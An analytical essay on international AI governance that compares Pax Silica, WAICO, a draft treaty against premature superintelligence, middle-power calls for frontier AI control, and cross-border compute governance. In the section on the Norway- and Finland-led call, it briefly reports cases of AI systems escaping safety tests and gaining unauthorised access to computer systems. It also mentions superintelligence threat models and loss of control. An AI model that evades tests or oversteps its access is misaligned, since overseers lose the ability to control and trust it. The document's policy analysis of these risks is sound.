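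The declaration is not legally binding. Signatories say they will cooperate on critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, manufacturing and AI infrastructure, which in practice means mapping supply chains, looking for projects to finance together and protecting sensitive technology. Early in 2026 the United States announced plans to put $250 million into an investment consortium for energy and minerals, less than a quarter of the cost the Paris Peace Forum blueprint projected for the year's most expensive training run.

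The AI Opportunity Statement, a separate American text, deals with wider access to AI and digital infrastructure. ITIF counts 35 signatory countries, some of which have not joined Pax Silica.

A signatory may face harder choices when it negotiates a particular project. The Philippines signed in April 2026 and plans a 4,000-acre industrial hub at New Clark City, north of Manila. In May the head of the government agency responsible for the site said the United States had asked for American law to apply in the zone and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity, and that his government had refused. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity and said the United States wanted legal certainty for investors. The declaration did not settle which country's law would apply in the zone.

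Some Europeans have a similar worry about export controls. Dutch officials and companies feared in June that the initiative would lead to more restrictions on ASML's sales to China, and critics in the EU said joining could weaken the EU's control over its own export policy.

### What a signature secures

Outlook Business' *China Or US?*, citing Reuters, reports that members of Pax Silica can take part in shared investment opportunities. Members do not gain a legal right to buy American chips or use American models. In June 2026, the month the group grew fastest, the United States cut foreign access to two models made by Anthropic. A member that loses access this way has no treaty under which to complain.

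Signing Pax Silica did not exempt Singapore from American controls on chip exports. The licence rule of November 2026 covers Singapore, one of the first seven signatories, as well as Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, which all joined WAICO.

Signing may still help a government informally, for example by giving its officials better contacts in Washington or making investors more confident. But Washington can withdraw these advantages at any time. A state that wants a dependable supply of compute would need a firmer promise, such as a guaranteed number of chips or a notice period before new restrictions.

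### Who joined WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference in July 2025, almost five months before Pax Silica existed. Press reports often call WAICO China's alternative to the American group, which describes the rivalry reasonably well but wrongly implies that Pax Silica came first.

Twenty-nine countries signed the World AI Cooperation Organization's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, named all 29, and Qianlong, a Beijing news site, named eight more that signed on 30 and 31 July.

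| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
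| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

These make 37. By 12 August, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, counted 38 founding members, according to Anna Sytnik's article *Интеллектуальное большинство* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. No member of the G7 or the EU has signed.

Sytnik, who sits on a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies, points out that the group is divided. Seven of its 11 members signed, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not. India and the Emirates are in Pax Silica instead. Bangladesh, which the United States has invited into Pax Silica, chose to be an observer at WAICO. Singapore was still considering an invitation from WAICO when Sytnik wrote.

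### How WAICO would decide

Sytnik's article summarises the text of the agreement, which Russia's foreign ministry has published. WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation open to every state, and it may deal only with civilian uses of AI. Each member has one vote on the council, which tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by two-thirds of the votes.

If all 38 founders join and vote, a decision therefore needs 26 votes. China has one vote and no veto. The 13 African states in the table could block a decision if they voted together, though they have very little of the world's compute. The United States faced no equivalent risk in 1964, when it held a majority in Intelsat, and China has made a real concession on paper by accepting it.

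Sytnik doubts that equal votes will mean equal influence. The headquarters will be in Shanghai, and the Chinese government is the depositary, so it keeps the official text and receives members' acceptances. WAICO has only two permanent bodies, the council and a secretariat. Members must consider regional balance when they choose the council's chair and staff the secretariat, but the agreement does not require the chair to rotate among regions. It also does not create a standing panel of independent scientists, although WAICO intends to help align AI rules and technical standards. A government with few AI experts may therefore have to vote on drafts it cannot easily check.

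Funding could be another source of influence. Members will pay annual contributions, and WAICO may also earn income from joint projects. The council can accept voluntary funds from states, companies and individuals. According to Sytnik, the agreement doesn't limit the share that one donor may provide, or require a public register of donations or a procedure for conflicts of interest. China is the most likely large donor, so WAICO's programmes might run short of money if the council outvoted China.

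Members that disagree about the agreement must consult each other, but nobody can force them into arbitration. This protects China and every small member from an adverse ruling.

Sytnik's criticisms carry some weight because Russia is a founder of WAICO and she supports its participation. She concludes that WAICO has yet to prove it is truly multilateral, and advises Moscow to treat it as one channel among several.

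### Is the agreement in force?

Signing made the 38 states founders, but most still have to accept the agreement under their own laws. China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, according to the published decision. According to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, a foreign ministry spokesman said three days later that China was the first country to approve the agreement and would continue working to get the organisation running.

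Russia came next. Vesti, a state broadcaster's news site, reported on 18 November that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting the agreement. The decree instructed the foreign ministry to notify China.

The Russian business site Klerk.ru then reported that the agreement took effect on 26 November. It gave the same date for Russia's decree, so it may have confused the two. A Russian decree can take effect without bringing a treaty into force for other states, and approval by two of 38 founders would be an unusually low, though not impossible, threshold for a new international organisation. It therefore remains uncertain whether the agreement is in force. As depositary, the Chinese government could settle this by announcing which states have completed their acceptance and when the agreement entered into force.

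This uncertainty also affects how easily a founder can back out. A state that has signed but not accepted the agreement can decide not to join without having to withdraw as a member.

### What the two bodies do instead of regulating compute

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | By signing the declaration, in practice with Washington's approval | Open to every state |
| Obligations | Political promises to cooperate on supply chains | Annual contributions and cooperation on civilian AI |
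| Decisions | Each government decides what to carry out | One vote each, by consensus or otherwise two-thirds |
| Outsiders | May miss shared investments, but can still deal with members | May attend as observers, as Bangladesh has chosen to do |
| Leaving | A government stops taking part | A signatory may decline to ratify |
| Work related to compute | Investment in minerals, chips and data centres | Training, standards, shared projects and help finding suppliers |

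Pax Silica could influence who has compute, since its members discuss export controls as well as investment. But each government still issues its own export licences, as in the older supplier groups. The declaration sets no compute threshold, and Pax Silica does not inspect data centres.

WAICO's aims include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a regional communications body. The Russian news agency New Day reported that Russia's government also lists more consistent technical standards, compatible systems and support for open-source software among these aims. Sytnik adds that WAICO would help match countries that need AI technology with suppliers.

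China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places and new centres for applying AI, which it would set up with regional groups. It also plans to give 30 countries its MAZU weather-warning system. These offers could be more useful to a poor country than a seat in negotiations over frontier models it cannot build. But they would provide little compute, and WAICO, unlike EuroHPC, has no stock of chips to share.

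Access to Chinese models is not guaranteed either. Outlook Business reports that Beijing has been considering limits on foreign access to some of its advanced models. Many Chinese models are open, and Beijing cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, but it can stop its companies from releasing new versions.

### A map of AI bodies, and where WAICO falls on it

In June 2026, before any country had signed, Guey, Bougault and colleagues tried to determine in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* whether WAICO filled a real gap or only gave China an organisation of its own. They compared its proposed design with 14 other AI bodies and documents, including the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe convention and the African Union's AI strategy. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

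They recorded how each body admits members and placed it on a scale from 0, a small club, to 1, a universal body. They then read its founding documents and gave each of several principles a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how much emphasis it received. Five of these scores make up an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The EU's AI Act scores −2, the Council of Europe convention −1.5, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics +1 and WAICO +2. The BRICS statement on AI also scores +2, but only BRICS members could take part in it. WAICO therefore shares its position on the map only with China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, a declaration without an organisation behind it. Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing organisation combines open membership, no test of political values and an agenda that puts development first.

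The index is biased towards positive scores because it adds three principles and subtracts only two. A body that gave full weight to all five would score +1 and appear to lean towards sovereignty and development. Averaging each side before subtracting would correct this without changing the main result. On the new scale, from −1 to +1, WAICO would score at least 0.5 whatever its scores on the individual principles, while UNESCO would score at most 0.33.

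A more serious problem is that the paper compares China's promises with other bodies' rules. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that founding statements are usually broad and generous, while negotiated laws are more specific. They give WAICO the full score of 1 for breadth because any state may join, although its 38 founders amount to about a fifth of the UN's membership. They also did not test whether independent readers would assign the same scores.

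They made three predictions that others can now check against the list of founders. They expected WAICO to attract mainly developing countries, to impose no test of values, and to share few members with the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly advanced economies that emphasises human rights and democratic values. All three have held up so far. Only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to the Global Partnership and have also signed the WAICO agreement. The predictions were fairly safe, though, because US allies might have stayed out of any AI organisation that China set up in Shanghai, whatever its entry rules.

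WAICO scored 1 out of 5 for formal structure in the paper because in June it had no charter, voting rules or defined membership. The July agreement supplies all three and provides for a secretariat and contributions, so WAICO would now score much higher on that measure, even though it is not yet fully running.

Pax Silica is the largest omission from the paper's 15 cases. It doesn't fit the paper's contrast between Western clubs that screen members for shared values and open bodies that do not. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan would struggle to pass a test of liberal democracy, yet all three have signed. Washington seems to choose partners based on what they can supply and whether it trusts them. Pax Silica focuses more on production than on rights or safety, so the main American and Chinese groupings now compete partly over investment and technology. The paper's map was not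 designed to show that competition.

Guey and colleagues think WAICO will probably work as a caucus where developing countries agree on positions to take to larger forums such as the UN. That seems plausible, and members would not have to give up anything to join. The prediction holds only if other governments leave them free to join.

### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration on 26 June 2026 (Kemelova, *Kazakhstan Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative to Advance AI Economy*, The Astana Times, 2026). It was the first Central Asian country to do so, according to *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026). Helberg welcomed Kazakhstan and stressed its large reserves of minerals used in chips and other advanced technology, the Russian-language outlet RTVI reported.

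Twenty days later, Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement too. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, went to Shanghai and praised China's leadership. He said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. Joining both groups fits Kazakhstan's long-standing policy of trying to stay on good terms with Russia, China and the West at once. Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* notes that Kazakhstan is the only state in both.

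Neither set of rules forbade a state from joining both bodies. Sytnik finds that the WAICO agreement does not ban other memberships, and Pax Silica had no formal procedure for expelling a signatory.

The State Department then drafted a letter warning the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement against "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", according to Reuters, which saw the draft. The draft did not name China. It called a Pax Silica signature a commitment and told governments to "choose deliberately", according to Outlook Business. An American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways".

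The IBTimes UK headline *US Tells 35 Allies To Choose Sides* goes further than the evidence. The draft letter was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it or whether the wording would change. The department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". It is unclear whether any government received the letter. Kazakhstan was still listed as a Pax Silica signatory in November, so if Washington delivered the warning, it had not visibly acted on it by then.

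### Should membership be exclusive?

American officials argue that overlapping commitments could weaken shared export controls and technology standards, IBTimes UK reports. The argument has some merit. If Pax Silica's members discuss which Chinese companies to cut off, they will speak less freely with a government that is also planning projects with Beijing. A country's signature also means more to investors if it limits the country's other commitments.

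But an exclusive rule cannot add members to Pax Silica. Suppose one government values Pax Silica at 5 and WAICO at 3, and another values them the reverse. Each gets 8 if it may join both. If they must choose, the first stays in Pax Silica and China loses a member, while the second leaves Pax Silica for WAICO. The rule helps Washington only if keeping the first government out of WAICO matters more to it than losing the second.

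Kazakhstan could be either kind. It borders China and trades heavily with it, while Pax Silica offers investment that may not arrive. Expelling Kazakhstan would also hurt the United States, which wants its minerals, so Barrett's warning about penalties that harm the enforcer too much to carry out applies here. As a founder of WAICO, Kazakhstan could also gain time by delaying ratification without renouncing its signature.

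The threat may work better on governments that have not yet decided, such as Singapore, which has far more business with American technology companies to protect. Even there, Washington would have a stronger case if it offered members something outsiders could not get, such as an exemption from chip licences or a promise of continued access to American models. So far it has kept its freedom to restrict both chips and models, while asking partners to give up some of their own freedom. It also agreed to its own AI dialogue with China in September 2026, which makes it harder to argue that partners should avoid a Chinese-led forum altogether.

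A narrower rule would address the officials' main concern more directly. Pax Silica could bar its members from passing on controlled chips or confidential information, but leave them free to attend WAICO's meetings and training courses. Intelsat similarly asked its members to consult before they set up competing satellite systems, but didn't forbid them.

A state can easily belong to both bodies today because each requires little of its members. It could still belong to both if they began to regulate compute, since it could obey two limits on training by keeping to the lower one. Joint membership would become impossible if each body required its members to deny chips to countries in the other.

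## Two starting points: a US–China draft treaty and the 2026 calls from other states

Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO limits what its members may train. A body that set such limits could start with the United States and China, which together host about 90% of the world's AI compute according to the Paris Peace Forum, and bring in other states later. Or other states could agree among themselves first and then try to win over the two largest powers. A draft treaty that four researchers published in November 2025 starts with the United States and China. Since September 2026, the UN secretary-general, the French and British governments, and a group led by Norway and Finland have each sought much wider backing for common rules.

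### What the draft treaty would limit

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty to stop every country from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The ban would last until developers could build ASI safely, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has warned for years that ASI could kill everyone. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and they call the numbers in it best guesses.

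The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and smaller runs are unrestricted. For further training of models that predate the treaty, the limit is 10²³ FLOP. Parties would also have to restrict research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips.

These limits are very low. The ban starts at a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a thousandth of the level in Forethought's plan. Between 50 and 100 models already exceeded that threshold in mid-2025. On the draft's assumptions about chip speed, JUPITER could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 hours if each of its 24,000 chips matched an H100. The ban would also restrict universities and public laboratories in mid-sized countries, which a limit on only the very largest training runs would not do.

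Each party would have 120 days to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) and move it into a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Owners would keep their chips and could go on running existing models.

### A council of two

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. It would act only by consensus, so each member would have a veto. The Council would appoint the Director-General of a technical body, which would track chips, monitor their use and propose changes to the rules.

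The Director-General can change the compute limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. Suppose researchers find a way to train equally capable models with a third of the operations. The Director-General could cut the ceiling from 10²⁴ to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP that day, and every party would have to comply. After 30 days the old limit would return unless both the United States and China had approved the new one.

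This is much faster than anything in the older treaties. The Montreal Protocol's Copenhagen adjustment needed no ratifications and still took ten months to become binding. But the draft leaves two gaps that negotiators would need to close. It gives each Council member a general veto over the technical body's decisions without specifying whether a member can use it before the 30 days are up. It also does not stop the Director-General from reissuing the same change on day 31.

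The Council can also amend the treaty by consensus of its members. Other parties may recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment binds them whether or not they accept it. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that revisions need "substantial support from the parties", but their draft treaty article does not require this. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose Board they cite as a model for the Council, does require two-thirds of its members to accept an amendment.

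The table shows how far a state's position depends on whether it sits on the Council.

| | United States and China | Other parties | Non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendments | Both must agree | May recommend them | No say |
| Urgent changes to limits | Either can let them lapse after 30 days | Must comply at once | Not legally bound, but may face sanctions or attack |
| Runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | May face sanctions or attack |
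| Inspections of suspected sites | Either can block one | May request one, but cannot block one | The Council may ask for information |
| Buying AI chips | Normally allowed, with tracking | Normally allowed, with tracking | Normally refused |
| Regular budget | Pay all of it | Pay nothing | Pay nothing |

Under the draft treaty, China and the United States would each let the other restrict AI training on its territory. For example, a Chinese inspector in Texas could refuse to let an American company start a medium-sized training run, and an American inspector could do the same in Shenzhen.

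The United States and China would be much less exposed to surprise inspections. A party must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's request, up to 20 times a year. But the request needs consensus, so either Council member could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model these visits, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The draft relies more on US and Chinese intelligence agencies. The technical body must give Washington and Beijing everything it learns, unfiltered, and parties must not hide relevant activities from each other's satellites.

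### What a third state gains and gives up

Suppose Brazil joins, and one of its universities has 200 H100s. The university wants to adapt an open American model to Brazilian law, using 5 × 10²² FLOP. On the draft's assumptions, this takes about three days of computing. Before the run starts, the Brazilian government must report the project and give the technical body supervised access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors must then visit the site and approve the run in writing. The university may use only training methods on an approved list.

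The technical body could exempt safe uses such as medical software, but either of the two Council members could veto an exemption. Brazil would have no vote on the list of methods, the exemptions or the size of the limit. The United States and China could also interview Brazil's AI researchers and place their own auditors in its riskiest laboratories.

In return, Brazil could keep its chips and buy more. It would pay nothing towards the regular budget. It could also demand an explanation from any party it suspected of cheating, and that party would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. Brazil's main gain would be safety, if ASI is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe. A government that thinks the danger is small would see mostly drawbacks.

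The draft's 15 articles include no procedure for a state such as Brazil to join, so they leave open whether the Council could turn an applicant away. They also give no criteria for a Council seat, although Scher and colleagues expect that states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development" may get one. The Netherlands could bargain for a seat because ASML is based there, but Brazil has no comparable company. Taiwan would follow the rules without joining, much as it accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the agency that carries them out.

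### Staying out and leaving

The penalty for staying out is harsher than under any of the bodies already operating. Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a non-party. They would also need the technical body's permission to sell it any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes phone processors and many less advanced chips. A non-party could still rent monitored chips in a member country through the cloud, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could stop this too.

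If a country seemed to be building ASI, any party could take what the draft calls protective actions against it, including sabotage, seizure of its chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Other parties would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review each attack afterwards, but since it decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

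The draft justifies these attacks as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training a model counts as one. A treaty also cannot take away the Charter rights of states that never joined it.

Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as one precedent. It is a poor argument for combining strikes with verification, because the International Atomic Energy Agency has not been able to account for Iran's enriched uranium since.

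A party may withdraw on 12 months' notice, four times as long as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. This would avoid a gap in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets a state build enrichment plants under inspection and then withdraw and keep them. But nobody could easily make the United States or China comply. Scher and colleagues mention some stronger options, including switches that would let each country shut down the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

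### The case for starting with two

The argument for this design starts with who could break an agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the limit elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. On these estimates, an agreement between the two countries matters far more than one among all the others, and it gives them time to bring the others in.

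The design also avoids the two main Soviet objections to the Baruch Plan. China would have the same veto as the United States, and both would have to register their chips within the same 120 days. The United States would lose more, since the draft would end its technological lead, as Scher and colleagues admit.

Its weakness is that it has the capacity to act but lacks other states' consent. The two members could raise or lower the limit for everyone, and a state that had surrendered control of its chips could only protest. Such a state might also doubt that the Council would last. If relations between Washington and Beijing broke down, neither could outvote the other, so no permanent change would pass, and each would still have inspectors in the other's data centres.

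Two powers can draft a treaty and still let other states shape it. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee of 18 nations. States without nuclear weapons then won stronger language on peaceful nuclear technology, an article on disarmament and a conference after 25 years to decide how long the treaty should last. Even so, China and France did not join until 1992. The draft AI treaty includes no similar stage for other states to negotiate changes, though its text is only meant as a starting point for negotiation.

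### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Chinese and US officials held talks on AI shortly before Xi Jinping visited the White House in September. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) describes the talks as candid and constructive. At the summit, the two presidents agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

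Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the US and Chinese leaders both accepted President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". But China's statement, as The Express Tribune reported it, called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

On 10 November, a week before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. He also said they wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

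Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route to their treaty. In the second stage, the United States and China would have a direct channel between officials, exchange yearly confidential reports on their most powerful systems and data centres, and warn each other before very large training runs. Limits would come only in the third stage. Bessent mentioned neither the reports nor the warnings.

The incident channel is still useful, since a government that sees an AI-driven cyberattack needs to find out quickly whether the other government ordered it. But the channel does not limit either country's developers. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, Business Standard reports, so a treaty designed to give up that leadership is a long way off. Other governments have no part in the dialogue and no right to its warnings.

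### The call led by Norway and Finland

The other approach began on 22 September 2026, when the Dutch government published a joint call for control of frontier AI. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was listed first, followed by Finland's president and prime minister. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts leaders and ministers from 21 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, plus the European Commission. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) counts 20 countries and the EU. It notes that the group includes the United Arab Emirates and other non-democracies.

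They cited recent cases in which AI systems had escaped safety tests and gained access to real computer systems without permission. They argued that developers should have to test each model before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess it. They also argued that governments should set common standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region get the expertise to judge the technology.

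They also asked UN members to consider creating an international body that would set standards, check compliance and convene states when AI reached agreed levels of capability. The endorsers, so far an informal coalition, did not commit to joining the body and left its membership, voting rules and powers to later talks.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing from this first list. Even if every country except the United States and China had signed, the group would have had only about a tenth of the world's compute.

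Several endorsers also depend on the United States, which could make them cautious. Norway, Finland, Germany, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates belong to Pax Silica, and the United States had made clear three weeks earlier that it opposed new AI institutions.

### Washington's request to the G20

The United States held the 2026 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, and opened a two-day meeting on AI in North Carolina on 1 September. According to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026), a White House official told Reuters before the meeting that Washington would ask members not to create new bodies to govern the technology. Canada planned to argue for more attention to safety and public trust. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended in person.

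The G20 could not have created a regulator anyway, because it has no power to compel its members. Stan points out that its declarations still matter because governments cite them to justify what they do at home. The declarations also require consensus, so the United States can block a sentence but needs the other members' agreement to add one.

The American request to create no new bodies is defensible. Kerry and colleagues also think it is too early to concentrate AI governance in one body, and a new institution could take years to set up. But Washington's dialogue with Beijing shows that it sees some risks as international. Without any new bodies, most governments would have to learn about those risks from the companies or from the United States and China.

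### Paris and Barbados

France, absent from the September list, organised its own call. President Emmanuel Macron held a remote meeting of governments and companies on 9 November, and his office announced a joint text the same day. According to Libnanews (2026), seven companies took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to prepare ways to shut down their models. Evaluations would cover misuse and loss of control, and a public directory would hold the non-sensitive results.

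Unlike the September call, the Paris text brought in companies that control frontier models. That makes its promises more practical in one respect, since outside experts cannot test a model unless the developer gives them access. However, the French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

The British and Japanese prime ministers joined the meeting too. Japan's Sanae Takaichi stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which suggests that wider participation required looser obligations. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, also backed the text, so his country has now supported both calls.

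At a conference in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop within a year a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management", with independent oversight (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). "Framework" is broad enough to cover a treaty, a declaration or a new agency. That breadth may help him keep more governments in the talks, but it postpones the argument over what they would have to accept.

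Beijing might prefer a process run through the UN to one run by American allies. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a study led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, recommends putting the UN at the centre of AI governance. Contributors included the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. The study is not a statement of government policy, and even if China supports UN leadership, it might not let a UN body inspect its data centres.

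### Britain's compact

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to bridge the two approaches through the G20, whose presidency Britain takes over for 2027. All six of the large powers missing from the September list are G20 members. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that he offered Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement.

Burnham set out his reasons to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He read from a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, warned that AI might advance faster than people could oversee it, while stressing that it was highly uncertain. Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* reports that Burnham wants the G20 to adopt an AI compact based on principles including human control, transparency and independent verification of how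 companies develop their models. But he conceded that governments would need to act before G20 leaders meet in November 2027.

Enikos's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) summarises, in Greek, a Politico report based on conversations with officials, ministers and industry leaders about the plan. One senior figure described an approach close to a coalition of the willing, modelled on the group of countries that supports Ukraine. Another thought success would be a huge victory for middle powers. Few people knew what form the compact would take. Burnham was expected to start private talks rather than make any major move when he received the presidency from Trump in Miami in December.

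A G20 compact needs the consent of the United States and China, whereas a coalition of the willing could go ahead without them. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) also argues that Britain needs the support of both countries. If Washington refused even mild wording, Britain would have to choose between a text that everyone could sign and a stronger one that did not cover most of the world's compute.

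According to Enikos, Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who hosted the G20's London summit in April 2009, during the financial crisis. The summit set up the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators without a treaty. This is a good precedent for what a compact could create but a weaker one for how to reach agreement, because in 2009 American banks had just failed and the American government wanted tighter international rules.

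Britain also plans to seek international agreement before it passes its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That reverses Belfield's order, in which national regulation comes first. The compact could build on a British law, which might also persuade other governments that Burnham was serious.

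### What can the other states do without the two largest?

The best reason to begin with willing states is that they can start now and write the rules together. They can train inspectors, compare test results and settle what counts as a serious incident. If a disaster later changed minds in Washington or Beijing, the US and China could join a working system instead of designing one in a crisis.

Such agreements can change behaviour even among outsiders. In 1997 Canada and Norway helped to lead negotiations on a ban on anti-personnel landmines. More than 160 states joined, though the United States, Russia and China never did, and the legal trade in these mines almost disappeared. But after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided that they needed mines again and left the treaty. Governments may abandon a limit on AI in the same way if a rival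 outside it pulls ahead.

These states are willing to join an agreement but lack the capacity to make it effective, which is a more serious problem for AI than it was for landmines. A country that gives up its own mines removes a danger from its own territory, but limiting its own training runs does little to protect it from a model that someone else is training in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia.

The endorsers still have some leverage. Any government can require tests before a company sells a model in its territory, and few developers would willingly give up the European, Canadian and Australian markets together. Such a requirement would not cover a model that a company uses only internally. The endorsers include the Netherlands, where ASML is based, so they could go further and make exports of its chipmaking machines depend on safety rules. The September call contains no such threat, and carrying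 it out would reduce ASML's sales and might lead Washington to retaliate.

The other states may have the most influence if the United States and China ever negotiate limits. Like the states without nuclear weapons in 1967, governments that had already agreed on common demands could ask for a say before they handed over control of their chips. One modest demand could be that permanent changes to the limits need the approval of a majority of the other parties as well as both Council members. The Director-General would keep the power to tighten limits for 30 days. The United States and China would keep their vetoes and the other states would gain a collective one, but this would make it harder to keep a necessary limit in place.

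## What fails when the body governs compute

Members of any agreement to limit AI training will have to apply it to chips, which are in some ways harder to govern than plutonium or CFCs. A reactor is in the country responsible for it, and a kilogram of plutonium will be no more dangerous in three years than it is today. But a company can rent chips on another continent, engineers need less compute each year to reach the same capability, and anyone who holds a finished model can copy it. Researchers have proposed remedies, but most would require members to give up more control than older international bodies did.

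### Chips in one state, users in another

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, gained the use of more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to Morales (2026) in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. The United States does not let Nvidia sell these chips to China. Nscale, a British company, supplies the computing power from a data centre in Norway to Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore that accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Running at 40% of their rated speed, 2,000 of these chips could in about two months perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

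Several states could be held responsible for a training run like that. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides control over compute into three levels: the territory where the chips are located, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. Here those are Norway, Britain and the United States. The levels leave out the customer because they describe how far a country depends on others for its compute. A limit on training would need the customer as a fourth level, since the customer decides what to train. In this case that adds Singapore, where Spring is based, and China, where its parent company is based.

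| State | Connection | What its government could do | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Hosts the chips | Inspect the building or cut its power | Knowledge of who the real customer is |
| United Kingdom | Home of Nscale | Order Nscale to check and report its customers | A right to enter the building |
| United States | Home of Nvidia | Require a licence for chips that serve Chinese companies | A way to see what the chips compute |
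| Singapore | Home of Spring | Order Spring to report its training runs | Access to the machines |
| China | Home of ByteDance | Order ByteDance to obey a limit | Access to the machines |

All five governments have a plausible legal claim, because international law lets a state regulate both its own territory and its own companies abroad. But a claim gives a government real control only if it can enforce the claim, the company cooperates, or other states have agreed to help, as Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* The host state usually has the advantage. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that a state struggles to enforce its rules on computers abroad, and that other governments may contest the attempt.

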